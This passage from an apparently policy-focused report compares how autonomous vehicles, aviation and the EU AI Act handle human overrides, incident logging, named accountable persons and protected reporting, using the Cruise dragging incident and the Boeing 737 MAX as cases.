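The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA, 2025) did not necessarily oppose dropping disengagement reports, but it called the new term for a system failure "entirely subjective". Suppose a test driver brakes because the car has not slowed for a cyclist. The old definition required the company to report this if safety required the driver to act, whereas the new one requires a report only if the driver was responding to a system failure, and the company may argue that nothing had malfunctioned. Leaving out such takeovers is a real loss because they are the closest thing in the record to a human correcting a machine's judgement.

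The city also objected to the limit on braking reports. San Francisco has seen more automated driving than anywhere else in California, but it has almost no roads other than freeways with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so hard braking for a pedestrian on a city street will almost never appear in the data. The DMV reasonably wanted to avoid collecting reports of thousands of harmless stops, but it could have kept the 35 mph threshold and added an exception for braking near pedestrians and cyclists.

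The definition of an immobilisation also has a gap. SFMTA warned that a company might not count a car that waits 20 minutes for advice from a remote employee and then drives on. Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips after the December blackout, so many of those 1,593 stops might not have counted either.

None of the new reports fits a car that drives steadily into danger. On 11 November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways after several had driven into active construction zones. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A car that enters a closed lane at a steady speed may not have stopped, braked hard or detected a fault. Unless it crashes, the only record would come from a police officer who happened to see it.

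### The Cruise crash and the paused video

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The collision threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise showed the DMV a video of the crash the next day. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had meant to let the DMV see the dragging in the video rather than describe it, but that a poor internet connection had interfered and they never mentioned the dragging aloud.

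The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The fines came later and were small:

- California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, fined Cruise $112,500.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, imposed a penalty of $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports.
- Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to filing a false report, under an agreement with federal prosecutors that let it avoid a trial.

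Together these fines come to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing its permits did the company far more harm. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in late 2024. The fines were against the company, although its chief executive resigned and it dismissed nine other executives.

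A disengagement report would not have helped here, because there was no driver to take over. The evidence was the car's recording, which Cruise held and chose how to present. A regulator in this position needs direct access to the original file. Aviation investigators, for example, read an aircraft's flight recorder themselves instead of watching the airline's presentation of it. California's new rules let the DMV request video and other data about an incident, but companies only have to make a good-faith effort to answer within a reasonable time. The DMV dropped its proposed fixed deadlines after companies objected.

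An employer's override log raises the same problem. If only the employer can read the full log, it can leave out embarrassing entries, and an auditor who sees only a summary will not know. An independent copy of each entry, made at the time of the decision, would protect against this better than a larger fine.

### Who answers when nobody is driving

When a self-driving test car crashes with a test driver on board, the driver tends to get the blame. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. They accused the test driver of watching a television show on her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had a duty to watch the road, but Uber had designed the job so that one person spent hours watching a car drive itself. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits at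 least part of the case.

A driverless car has no one in the driver's seat, so California directs its notices of noncompliance to the manufacturer. Police officers have been able to issue them since 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Global Tech. The officer leaves the notice in the car or mails it, and the manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

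Police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notices they issue, so the department relies on the manufacturer to pass on complaints about itself. Requiring the police to send each notice to the DMV and the company at the same time would solve this with little extra work. A notice also carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their licence. SFMTA expects officers to issue few notices because they have to write a narrative on the form instead of ticking boxes as they do on an ordinary ticket.

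The DMV has better options now than it had with Cruise. In August 2023, when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency vehicles, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. It can now limit a company's fleet size, area, hours or types of road. The freeway ban on Waymo used this power and applied to both its deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other US markets. Such a restriction costs the company money every day, and the company can get it lifted by showing that it has fixed the problem.

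California still doesn't name an individual who is accountable for the cars' driving. The DMV dropped a plan to issue permits to remote assistants, the employees who advise a car when it gets stuck, because the car keeps control of the driving. That is a fair reason not to hold the assistants accountable, but it doesn't establish who inside the company should be.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by making a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, legally responsible for how an authorised car drives itself. If a car can travel without anyone on board in charge of it, a licensed operator is responsible for tasks such as handling breakdowns. A person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car behaves while it is driving itself. The authorities can fine the company, order it to put things right, or suspend its authorisation.

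The Act also makes a nominated individual responsible for the information that the company gives the authorities. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information, and the nominated individual can be guilty too. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years in cases involving a death or serious injury. Like a UK senior manager, the individual has some protection if they acted with proper care, but here the individual must prove it.

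If Cruise had operated in London under these rules and shown officials the same video, the nominated individual would have had a strong personal reason to make sure somebody mentioned the dragging. But that person would be accountable for what the company told the regulator, not for the decision to make the car pull over after a crash. Dealing with an engineer who designed that manoeuvre badly would still be up to the company. This seems right, since a criminal charge for an honest design error would encourage engineers to hide their mistakes.

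None of this has been tried on a real company. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the full scheme depends on detailed regulations, and the government has been aiming to implement it in the second half of 2027. In 2025 the government announced that small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses could start from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

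## Accountable managers and protected incident reports in aviation

Engineers who fear punishment may hide their mistakes, and much of aviation's safety system addresses this problem. European law requires each airline to name one executive who is responsible for safety and controls the money to pay for it. The law also largely protects pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics who report their own errors. Researchers have proposed copying parts of this system for AI in hospitals and elsewhere.

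### The executive who controls the money

The named executive is called the accountable manager. Britain kept the EU rule after Brexit, and its regulator is the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). Under the CAA's *ORO.GEN.210 Personnel requirements*, the accountable manager must have the authority to ensure that the airline can finance all its activities and carry them out according to the rules. The CAA's *CAMO.A.305 Personnel requirements* sets a similar condition for companies that manage aircraft maintenance.

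Suppose an airline's head of maintenance asks for two more inspectors and the finance director refuses. After an accident, the head of maintenance could say he had no money, and the finance director could say she knew nothing about aircraft. The accountable manager could not use either excuse, because he could have paid for the inspectors.

Under the CAA's guidance for maintenance firms, *AMC1 145.A.30(a) Personnel requirements*, the accountable manager is normally the chief executive and doesn't need technical knowledge. If someone else takes the role, the firm should show that this person has direct access to the chief executive and enough funding. Other named managers supply the technical expertise and answer to the accountable manager.

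The FCA, by contrast, expects a bank's senior managers to have some understanding of their AI systems. Aviation's approach may suit a fast-changing technology better, because a chief executive can know what his experts asked for and whether they got it, even though he can't follow every update to a model.

An airline needs the regulator's approval to change its accountable manager. Under EU rules, not having one is among the most serious breaches, in the same category as falsifying documents. The regulator must act at once and can limit, suspend or revoke the airline's certificate. For lesser breaches, the airline normally gets up to three months to fix the problem. Sanctions under these rules fall on the company, and national law determines whether the manager also faces a fine or prosecution. Either way, the manager has a strong reason to comply, because the airline can't fly without a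 certificate.

No study seems to isolate the effect of naming an accountable manager. Airlines have become much safer over the decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control improved at the same time.

### Recorders and written reports

Aviation keeps several kinds of record, and different people read them:

| Record | Contents | Main reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight data recorder | Measurements such as speed, control positions and whether the autopilot is on, usually for the last 25 hours | Accident investigators |
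| Cockpit voice recorder | Speech and sounds in the cockpit for the last 2 hours, or 25 hours on many newer aircraft | Accident investigators |
| Flight data monitoring | Data from routine flights | The airline's safety staff |
| Mandatory occurrence report | A written account of an event that endangered an aircraft or could have | The airline and the national authority |
| Confidential report | A written account of a mistake or hazard, with the reporter's identity removed | An independent body, such as NASA in the United States |

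The two recorders together come close to an override record. The data recorder shows when a pilot disconnects the autopilot, and the voice recorder may capture the crew discussing why. Pilots don't have to choose a reason from a menu afterwards, as the Boston doctors did when they dismissed drug warnings. But the voice recording can soon be overwritten. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the voice recorder stored only two hours and kept running after the landing, so it recorded over the event.

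Flight data monitoring reveals problems that never become accidents. An airline can see, for instance, that crews often disconnect the autopilot late on the approach to one airport, and then ask whether the procedure there is at fault. EU rules require non-punitive programmes of this kind for large aeroplanes.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), staff must report certain events within 72 hours, and their employer then has another 72 hours to inform the authority. The employer must also analyse the event and normally send its final findings within three months. Staff may report other hazards voluntarily, and authorities generally handle these reports like compulsory ones, according to *4.1 What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The reports go into a shared European database, so a regulator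 in Portugal can learn from an incident in Finland. The database held 953,633 reports by the end of 2014, according to EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2014*.

### What just culture protects

The regulation calls its approach to mistakes a "just culture". Employers and authorities should not punish front-line staff for acts or decisions that fit their training and experience, but they need not tolerate gross negligence, deliberate violations or destructive acts.

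A mechanic who fits the wrong bolt at the end of a night shift and reports it the next morning should keep her job. Her employer may not use the report against her, and the state should generally not take action over an unintentional breach that it knows about only from her report. A mechanic who signed for an inspection he never did would not have these protections.

Under *Article 16 Protection of the information source*, a reporter loses protection for wilful misconduct. A reporter also loses it for severe and obvious disregard of an obvious risk, combined with a profound failure of professional care, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Each organisation must also consult staff representatives and adopt internal rules on how it will apply just culture. These rules matter because a mechanic will probably decide whether to report based on how her manager treated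 the last person who did.

The protection has gaps. It doesn't override national criminal law, so a prosecutor may still bring charges. In 2019, Switzerland's highest court upheld the conviction of an air traffic controller over an incident in which two airliners came too close and nobody was hurt. The European Commission found that 11 member states had not designated the body that is supposed to hear complaints from reporters who suffer reprisals, and it opened infringement cases.

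### Whether protection increases reporting

Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 incident reports a year before a 2001 law gave them confidentiality and protection from punishment. In the first year of the new system they filed more than 900. Incidents almost certainly did not become 60 times more common, so controllers must have left most of them unreported before the law.

Besides adding protection, the new system made it an offence not to report. That duty is hard to enforce when only the controller knows about the mistake, so it probably could not have produced such a large increase alone.

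In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the scheme the following year and has since received more than 2 million reports. NASA removes names before sharing any report. A pilot who reports within 10 days and has a clean record for the past five years can usually avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

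The European Commission (2021) found that the 2014 regulation had increased the number of reports across the EU and improved the quality of the data. Its review also described difficulties in applying just culture and listed national authorities' analysis and follow-up of incidents as an area for improvement.

### Investigators who don't assign blame

After a serious accident, an independent agency investigates to prevent another. It cannot fine anyone. In the United States, this agency is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is separate from the FAA. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is not to apportion blame or liability, and US law bars the board's final report from evidence in lawsuits for damages.

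Separating safety investigations from enforcement helps investigators get honest answers. A pilot who has just made a fatal error is more likely to explain what confused her if the person asking can't take away her licence. The separation doesn't give anyone immunity, because regulators, prosecutors and victims' lawyers can run their own inquiries.

The weakness is that investigators can only recommend changes. They depend on a regulator willing to impose them and on a manufacturer that has told the regulator the truth.

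### How pilots tried to override the 737 MAX

Both conditions failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. One of these jets crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which used no AI. It pushed the nose down when an external sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings.

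In principle, pilots could override MCAS. Switches on the control wheel interrupted it, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released them. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped other automatic nose-down movements on the 737, did not stop MCAS. Two switches between the pilots turned it off, but before the first crash Boeing had not told airline pilots that MCAS existed. Boeing had assumed that a crew would respond correctly within about four seconds, although a company pilot took more than 10 seconds in one of its simulator tests.

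The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit suggested the right switches to use, and they landed safely. In the maintenance log, the captain listed several warnings but not his use of the switches or the stall warning that shook his control column throughout the flight. The engineers therefore didn't know how serious the problem was, and released the aircraft for its next flight. The flight data recorder had recorded all of this, but flight recorders aren't routinely read overnight.

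After the first crash, Boeing told pilots which switches to use. The Ethiopian crew used them, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could barely move the tail by hand. They turned the electric power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

By then the FAA had the data from the Indonesian crash. Investigators had published it within a month, and an FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Good data and expert analysis were not enough to ground the plane. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, because the agency judged that a reminder to pilots would keep the risk acceptable in the meantime.

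### Certification work by Boeing's own staff

The FAA has long delegated some of its certification work to manufacturers because it lacks the staff to check every part itself. An FAA office of just over 40 people supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees who could act on the agency's behalf. Delegation makes some sense because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, but they also worked for a company that wanted to finish quickly and avoid expensive pilot training.

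Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016. Of those who answered, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Airline crews had been able to make protected reports for decades, but many of the people certifying the aircraft evidently didn't feel safe reporting pressure.

Under a law Congress passed in 2020, the FAA now approves the employees who do delegated work, and supervisors who interfere with them can face personal fines. Fining the supervisor makes more sense than fining the engineer, who may only be doing what the supervisor demanded.

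### The acquittal of Mark Forkner

Prosecutors charged one Boeing employee, Mark Forkner, with a crime. He had been the chief technical pilot for the MAX and dealt with the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* says that a grand jury indicted him on charges of deceiving that group by hiding a change that let MCAS operate at lower speeds. Prosecutors argued that he did so to spare Boeing the cost of extra training, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*.

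His lawyers answered that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the software changes, and that Boeing and the FAA had made him a scapegoat. Two of the indictment's six counts were dismissed before the trial, FlightGlobal reported. On 23 March 2022 the jury acquitted him of the other four after less than two hours, according to Koenig's *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. One juror thought the case was more about a corporate and regulatory failure to communicate, FLYING reported.

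Boeing had already settled. Plane & Pilot's *Boeing Test Pilot Found Not Guilty For His Role in MCAS Fiasco* puts the cost at roughly $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Most of the rest compensated airlines. Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later paid $1 million to settle a civil case about misleading investors.

The acquittal means the jury was not convinced that Forkner had committed fraud, which requires an intent to deceive. It doesn't prove that he told the FAA everything he should have. Even a conviction would have addressed only a small part of what went wrong, because Forkner did not design MCAS, decide that it should rely on one sensor, or set the schedule. He was the person who wrote to the regulator, so he left messages prosecutors could use. His position is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, although he had more control over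 what the FAA knew than the two crews had over MCAS.

An airline names its accountable manager before anything goes wrong. Unlike someone chosen for blame after a disaster, the manager knows about the duty when accepting the job and gets the budget to fulfil it. Boeing had no equivalent legal duty to name such a manager when it designed the MAX. The FAA did not extend a similar requirement, for an "accountable executive" who controls the money and staff, from airlines to aircraft manufacturers until 2024.

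Such an executive might have helped, but only if someone had told him about the problem. A chief executive doesn't normally know how many sensors a piece of software reads. He depends on engineers to tell him, and the 2016 survey suggests that many at Boeing would have hesitated. If a company names an accountable executive but doesn't protect the people below him, he may therefore not hear about the problems he is accountable for.

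### Proposals to copy aviation for AI

Carl Macrae, who studies safety at Nottingham University Business School, wants AI failures to be investigated like air crashes. *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) contrasts the film's Blade Runners, who hunt down and destroy rogue machines, with "tin kickers", air crash investigators who search wreckage to find out what happened. Macrae thinks AI governance too often resembles the first approach, because it looks for a culprit and asks which standard they broke. Air crash investigators look at the whole system, including the design, the working conditions and the regulator, and involve everyone affected.

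Macrae is right that finding a culprit often stops people looking further, but his own examples show that investigation alone has limits. The NTSB made recommendations to Tesla after a fatal crash in 2016, and Tesla did not acknowledge them. Airlines and aircraft manufacturers can't ignore accident reports so easily, because the regulator can turn recommendations into binding rules. An AI investigator would need the support of a regulator with similar powers.

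Ouyang's *Stratospheric safety standards* describes the main parts of a more detailed proposal for medicine by a team from MIT and other institutions. Clinicians who report unsafe AI tools would get limited immunity like that of pilots, an independent body like the NTSB would audit systems that malfunction, and doctors' training on AI tools would be more like pilots' training on aircraft. The researchers note that Congress took decades to build the American aviation safety system, which puts investigation and enforcement in separate bodies.

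Shared reports would be especially useful for AI because many hospitals use the same product. Suppose an ambient scribe invents a diagnosis once in 20,000 notes, and 50 hospitals each file 40,000 notes a year. If clinicians notice half of these errors, each hospital would see about one a year and might dismiss it as a fluke. A shared database would collect about 50 a year, enough to show whether the errors happen mostly with one accent or after one software update.

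Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with aviation, nuclear energy, food and medicines. In those four industries, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk, companies must demonstrate safety, and outside bodies inspect them repeatedly. Özcan found that AI relied mainly on companies governing themselves, although laws such as the EU AI Act now impose some duties. Protected reporting in aviation works alongside compulsory inspection, so a sector that copied only the protection would adopt the part companies like best and leave out the inspections.

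### Why aviation may be a special case

Aviation has advantages that most users of AI lack. There are relatively few airlines and even fewer manufacturers, so a regulator can know each of them. Crashes are impossible to hide. Every airline loses customers when people become afraid of flying, which gives competitors a reason to share what they learn. Pilots also share the risk because they are on board, whereas a loan officer loses nothing when the model wrongly refuses an applicant.

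This is a serious objection to copying the whole system, but it's weaker against protected reporting, because most aviation reports concern events that no passenger noticed. Protected reporting does depend on staff being able to see the error. A doctor who reads a draft note can recognise a diagnosis that her patient never had, and protection would give her a reason to report the error instead of quietly deleting it. A loan officer usually can't tell that a refusal was wrong, so in lending a complete log is more useful than a reporting scheme.

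English hospitals have tried to copy aviation, with mixed results. NHS staff file more than 2 million incident reports a year, far more than anyone can investigate properly. England got a national investigator of healthcare safety in 2017, three years after Macrae and Charles Vincent argued for one. The law now protects much of the evidence staff give the investigator. But in 2025 a government-commissioned review recommended moving the investigator into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and penalises hospitals. Staff might then talk less freely, for the same reason that American pilots preferred reporting to NASA rather than the FAA.

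A new scheme for AI should start with a narrow list of events to report. A hospital could ask for a report whenever an AI tool invents a diagnosis, names the wrong patient or misses an allergy, and leave spelling mistakes to the supplier's help desk.

### Europe's proposed rules for AI in aviation

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, describing them as detailed specifications written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

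EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that assists a person (Level 1), AI that acts under a person's oversight (Level 2) and advanced automation with little or no real-time human intervention (Level 3). It says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that authorities should ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. That question would have been worth asking about Boeing's four-second assumption. For Level 3, authorities should also ask who remains responsible. A draft concept paper from June (EASA, 2026) extends EASA's guidance to operations where the human is remote or absent.

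The most detailed guidance on records is in the previous version of that paper, from March 2024. EASA wants recording to start automatically before or when the AI system starts operating, and to continue for as long as it runs. It distinguishes three uses:

- The airline checks whether its crews use the system safely.
- The developer looks for changes in performance, such as inputs that no longer resemble those it planned for.
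- Accident investigators reconstruct what the system and the crew did. The data should show when cooperation between them broke down, which may require recording voices or images of the operator's workstation.

Most override logs in other sectors cover only the first use, and a log of final decisions would not show a crew and a system working against each other for several minutes. Banks and hospitals don't need crash-proof recorders, but they could give their AI suppliers regular access to data on failures.

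The proposed rules also address Mills's concern in finance that a model may change after someone has approved it. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that certified systems are not allowed to learn while in operation. Developers must train updates separately and introduce them through a documented process, so investigators will know which version was running.

Pilots are wary of the extra recording. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that nobody should use pilots' data to punish them or for commercial gain, and that any use should require pilots' collective consent. The first demand is close to existing just-culture rules. The second would go too far, because a union could block an audit that embarrassed its members. A better rule would let investigators and safety staff read the data without consent, but require consent or a court order to use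 it against a pilot.

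## The EU AI Act: one oversight rule for many sectors

EASA is writing its own AI rules because the EU's AI Act leaves aircraft mostly to aviation law. The Act applies directly to banks, recruiters, schools and police forces, and gives them largely the same duties. Its stated aim is a "uniform legal framework" (Council of the European Union, 2024, recital 1). Nobody can yet measure how well one oversight rule works across such different sectors, because the main duties don't start until December 2027.

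The duties cover systems the Act classes as high-risk. A stand-alone system is generally high-risk if the Act lists its use, as it does for recruitment, credit scoring, education and asylum. AI used as a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

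### What the provider has to build

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
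- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

The provider can build these measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

The provider must also equip the system to keep a log. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record "events" automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks or substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, or help the deployer monitor it in use.

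### Whether the log covers the human's decision

For most systems, Article 12 doesn't mention the human's decision. Suppose a hiring tool ranks 200 candidates, and a recruiter rejects the candidate ranked third and interviews the one ranked forty-fifth. The tool's log may contain the applications, the scores and the software version. If she sends the invitation from her own email account, the log won't include her decision, and the provider has arguably still complied with Article 12.

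A regulator could argue that overrides are relevant events, because frequent overrides may show that a system isn't working. This argument is fairly strong when the recruiter clicks "reject" inside the tool, but much weaker when she decides outside it. The Commission could settle this in guidelines. It was already required to issue them on Articles 12 and 14, and a 2026 amendment extended that requirement to Article 26, which covers deployers.

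Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), advises in a non-binding guide to human oversight that the system record both the action it proposed and the action the responsible person took. In one of its examples, a tool proposes how much aid a family should receive, and a public official confirms or changes the amount. Storing both amounts would let an auditor calculate the override rate. The agency using the tool would still have to add the official's reason and review time.

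Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. When the software runs on the provider's servers, the deployer may not control the logs, but the provider has a similar duty to keep them. Six months is too short to judge many overrides. For example, most loans that default do so later than that. A deployer that wants to know whether its staff make better decisions than the system will have to store more than the minimum, within the limits of data-protection law.

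### Two people to confirm a face

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The log must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

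This is the only place where Article 12 explicitly requires a record of the people involved. The record must identify them, but it doesn't have to include their reasons or whether they disagreed at first.

A second check can help a lot if it is independent. If each verifier would wrongly accept one false match in five and their errors were unrelated, both would accept only one in 25. But both see the same blurred image and know that the system has declared a match, so their errors will overlap and both will accept more than one in 25.

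The rule also has a large exception. Police, border and asylum authorities, who are among the most likely users of the technology, don't need two verifiers where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate.

Police who use AI to search recorded footage for a suspect generally need authorisation from a court or a similar authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They must document each use in the police file and send annual reports to both the AI and data protection regulators. Article 26 doesn't require any other deployers to report regularly to a regulator.

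### Article 26 and the named person

Guides for businesses sometimes overstate what deployers must do. For example, agentliability-eu.pages.dev interprets Article 26 as requiring "named persons" with documented competence. A reader could easily conclude that every deployer must give a regulator someone's name, as UK banks do with their senior managers.

*Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires deployers to assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. A "natural person" is a human being, not a company. The text doesn't require a regulator to approve these people, or the deployer to report when one of them leaves. The deployer does need to know whom it has assigned, and an investigating authority can ask, because deployers have a duty to cooperate.

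The person who oversees the system is also not necessarily the one who should answer for it. A bank could assign oversight to the loan officer in the first example and give no comparable duty to the head of lending, who sets the caseload. Fines for breaching Article 26 fall on the deployer, which is usually an organisation.

"Authority" is probably the most useful word in the article, because a manager who forbids overrides, as some did in Poland's employment service, would deny the assigned person that authority and put the organisation in breach. "Support" could be just as useful if regulators interpret it to include enough time, but the article doesn't define it.

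The 2026 amendment weakened a separate duty to train staff in using AI. Providers and deployers must now support their employees' AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. People who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

### A bank and a small recruiter under the same article

Article 26 applies both to a large bank that scores loan applicants and to a ten-person recruitment agency that filters job applications. The bank can meet several of the duties through systems it already has:

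| Duty | Bank | Recruitment agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assign oversight | Can choose from lending, risk and compliance staff | May have to choose the person who bought the tool and uses it every day |
| Monitor the system | Complies by following financial rules on internal governance | Must follow the provider's instructions and devise its own routine |
| Keep logs | Stores them with the records that financial law requires | Needs a new procedure |
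| Inform people | Tells loan applicants that it uses the system | Tells candidates that it uses the system |

The monitoring shortcut saves banks from doing the same work twice, but it makes the Act depend on the quality of financial regulation. A bank could have an excellent risk committee and still not know how often its loan officers catch the model's mistakes. Even with the shortcut, the bank must assign competent people to oversee the model.

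Unlike Article 26, EU banking law also requires banks to keep written statements of their senior managers' roles and duties, under a 2024 directive that countries had to put into national law by January 2026. An investigator who finds that a bank's reviewers had no time to read the files can therefore look up who was in charge of lending. At the agency, the owner is probably the only person who could be in charge, so a formal statement would add little. The agency's problem is more likely to be a lack of expertise, since its owner may never have tested a statistical model and no financial supervisor checks whether she has.

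The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. An agency with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay up to €60,000, and a bank with €10 billion up to €300 million. These limits seem fair, but a fine deters only if someone is likely to discover the breach.

A rejected candidate would know from the required notice that the agency used AI, but not whether anyone had read her application. She could complain to the national body that enforces equality law. That body can obtain documents through the authority that enforces the AI Act, which can request them from the agency. Someone outside the agency could therefore read its log, though probably only after someone has become suspicious.

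### Products that keep their own rules

For AI in products, the Act relies even more on existing law. The safety assessment that a medical device already goes through will also cover the Act's requirements on logging and oversight. Where a product's own law protects people at least as well, the Commission can exempt the product from the duplicated parts of the Act. It has until August 2027 to specify these cases.

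Articles 12, 14 and 26 don't apply directly to high-risk AI in cars and aircraft. The laws for each sector are supposed to adopt matching requirements over time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which also changed the training duty, moved machinery into this group in July 2026. The stated reasons were the overlap between the AI Act and machinery law, and the special nature of machinery.

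The move may have left a gap. By August 2028, the Commission must write the Act's logging and oversight requirements into machinery law, along with several of the provider's other duties. It doesn't have to include Article 26. Suppose a factory buys an industrial press with an AI system that stops it when a worker's hand gets too close. The manufacturer will still have to design the press so that people can oversee the AI, but the Act won't require the factory to assign that job to someone with the training and authority to do it. Workplace-safety law may fill the gap, and the Commission should check that it does before August 2028.

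### Why the duties start in 2027 and 2028

These duties were originally due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to those embedded in products a year later. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14 or 26.

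Missing standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. The Act requires people to be able to oversee a system "effectively", but doesn't specify how to test this. European standards bodies are supposed to turn the requirement into technical specifications. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, products that follow it are presumed to comply. Without one, each provider has to interpret the requirement itself and hope that regulators agree. The regulation also cites late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

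The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with limits of six and 12 months after it confirmed that they were ready. The Council and the European Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Fixed dates make planning easier and prevent slow standards committees from postponing the law indefinitely. But the duties could now start before the standards are finished, which is the problem the delay was meant to solve.

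The two relevant standards existed as drafts in 2026:

- **Logging.** The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went to national standards bodies for comment in May. A related international standard had reached its final draft by June, Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports.
- **Human oversight.** This was originally part of the same document as logging. The separate draft in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) came out on 7 August, and the public could comment until 7 October.

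According to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*, the European bodies were aiming to deliver their AI standards by the end of 2026 and had agreed to let drafts skip a stage after a favourable vote. If the oversight standard is six months late, providers will have only about half a year to redesign their products to meet it.

The standard may also be of little help to deployers. According to DIN, it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and it is not specific to any sector. It is therefore unlikely to specify how many applications one person at a recruitment agency can properly review in an hour.

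Some older systems may never come under the duties. If a provider sold a system before the relevant start date, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Selling one unit before that date is enough for this exemption to cover the whole model. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 and have none of the duties in Article 26, if the vendor first sold that model in early 2027 and has not significantly changed its design. Few AI products stay the same for two years, so vendors and regulators will probably argue about what counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

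### Override frequency as an indicator

The standards are still unfinished. For now, some of the most specific European advice on measuring oversight comes from the EDPS. It examined common misconceptions about human oversight in a 2025 paper, and in May 2026 it turned the paper's advice into a checklist for EU institutions.

Under the checklist, the institution should regularly review performance indicators, such as override frequency and the error detection rate, and report them to management. These two indicators are best used together, because override frequency alone could not have distinguished the two reviewers in the first example, whereas the error detection rate would have.

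Several other items could give content to the vague word "support" in Article 26:

- a maximum workload for each shift, and no other tasks while someone is overseeing the system;
- breaks after emotionally demanding or high-stakes decisions;
- the authority to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal;
- regular tests of how well staff decide without the system.

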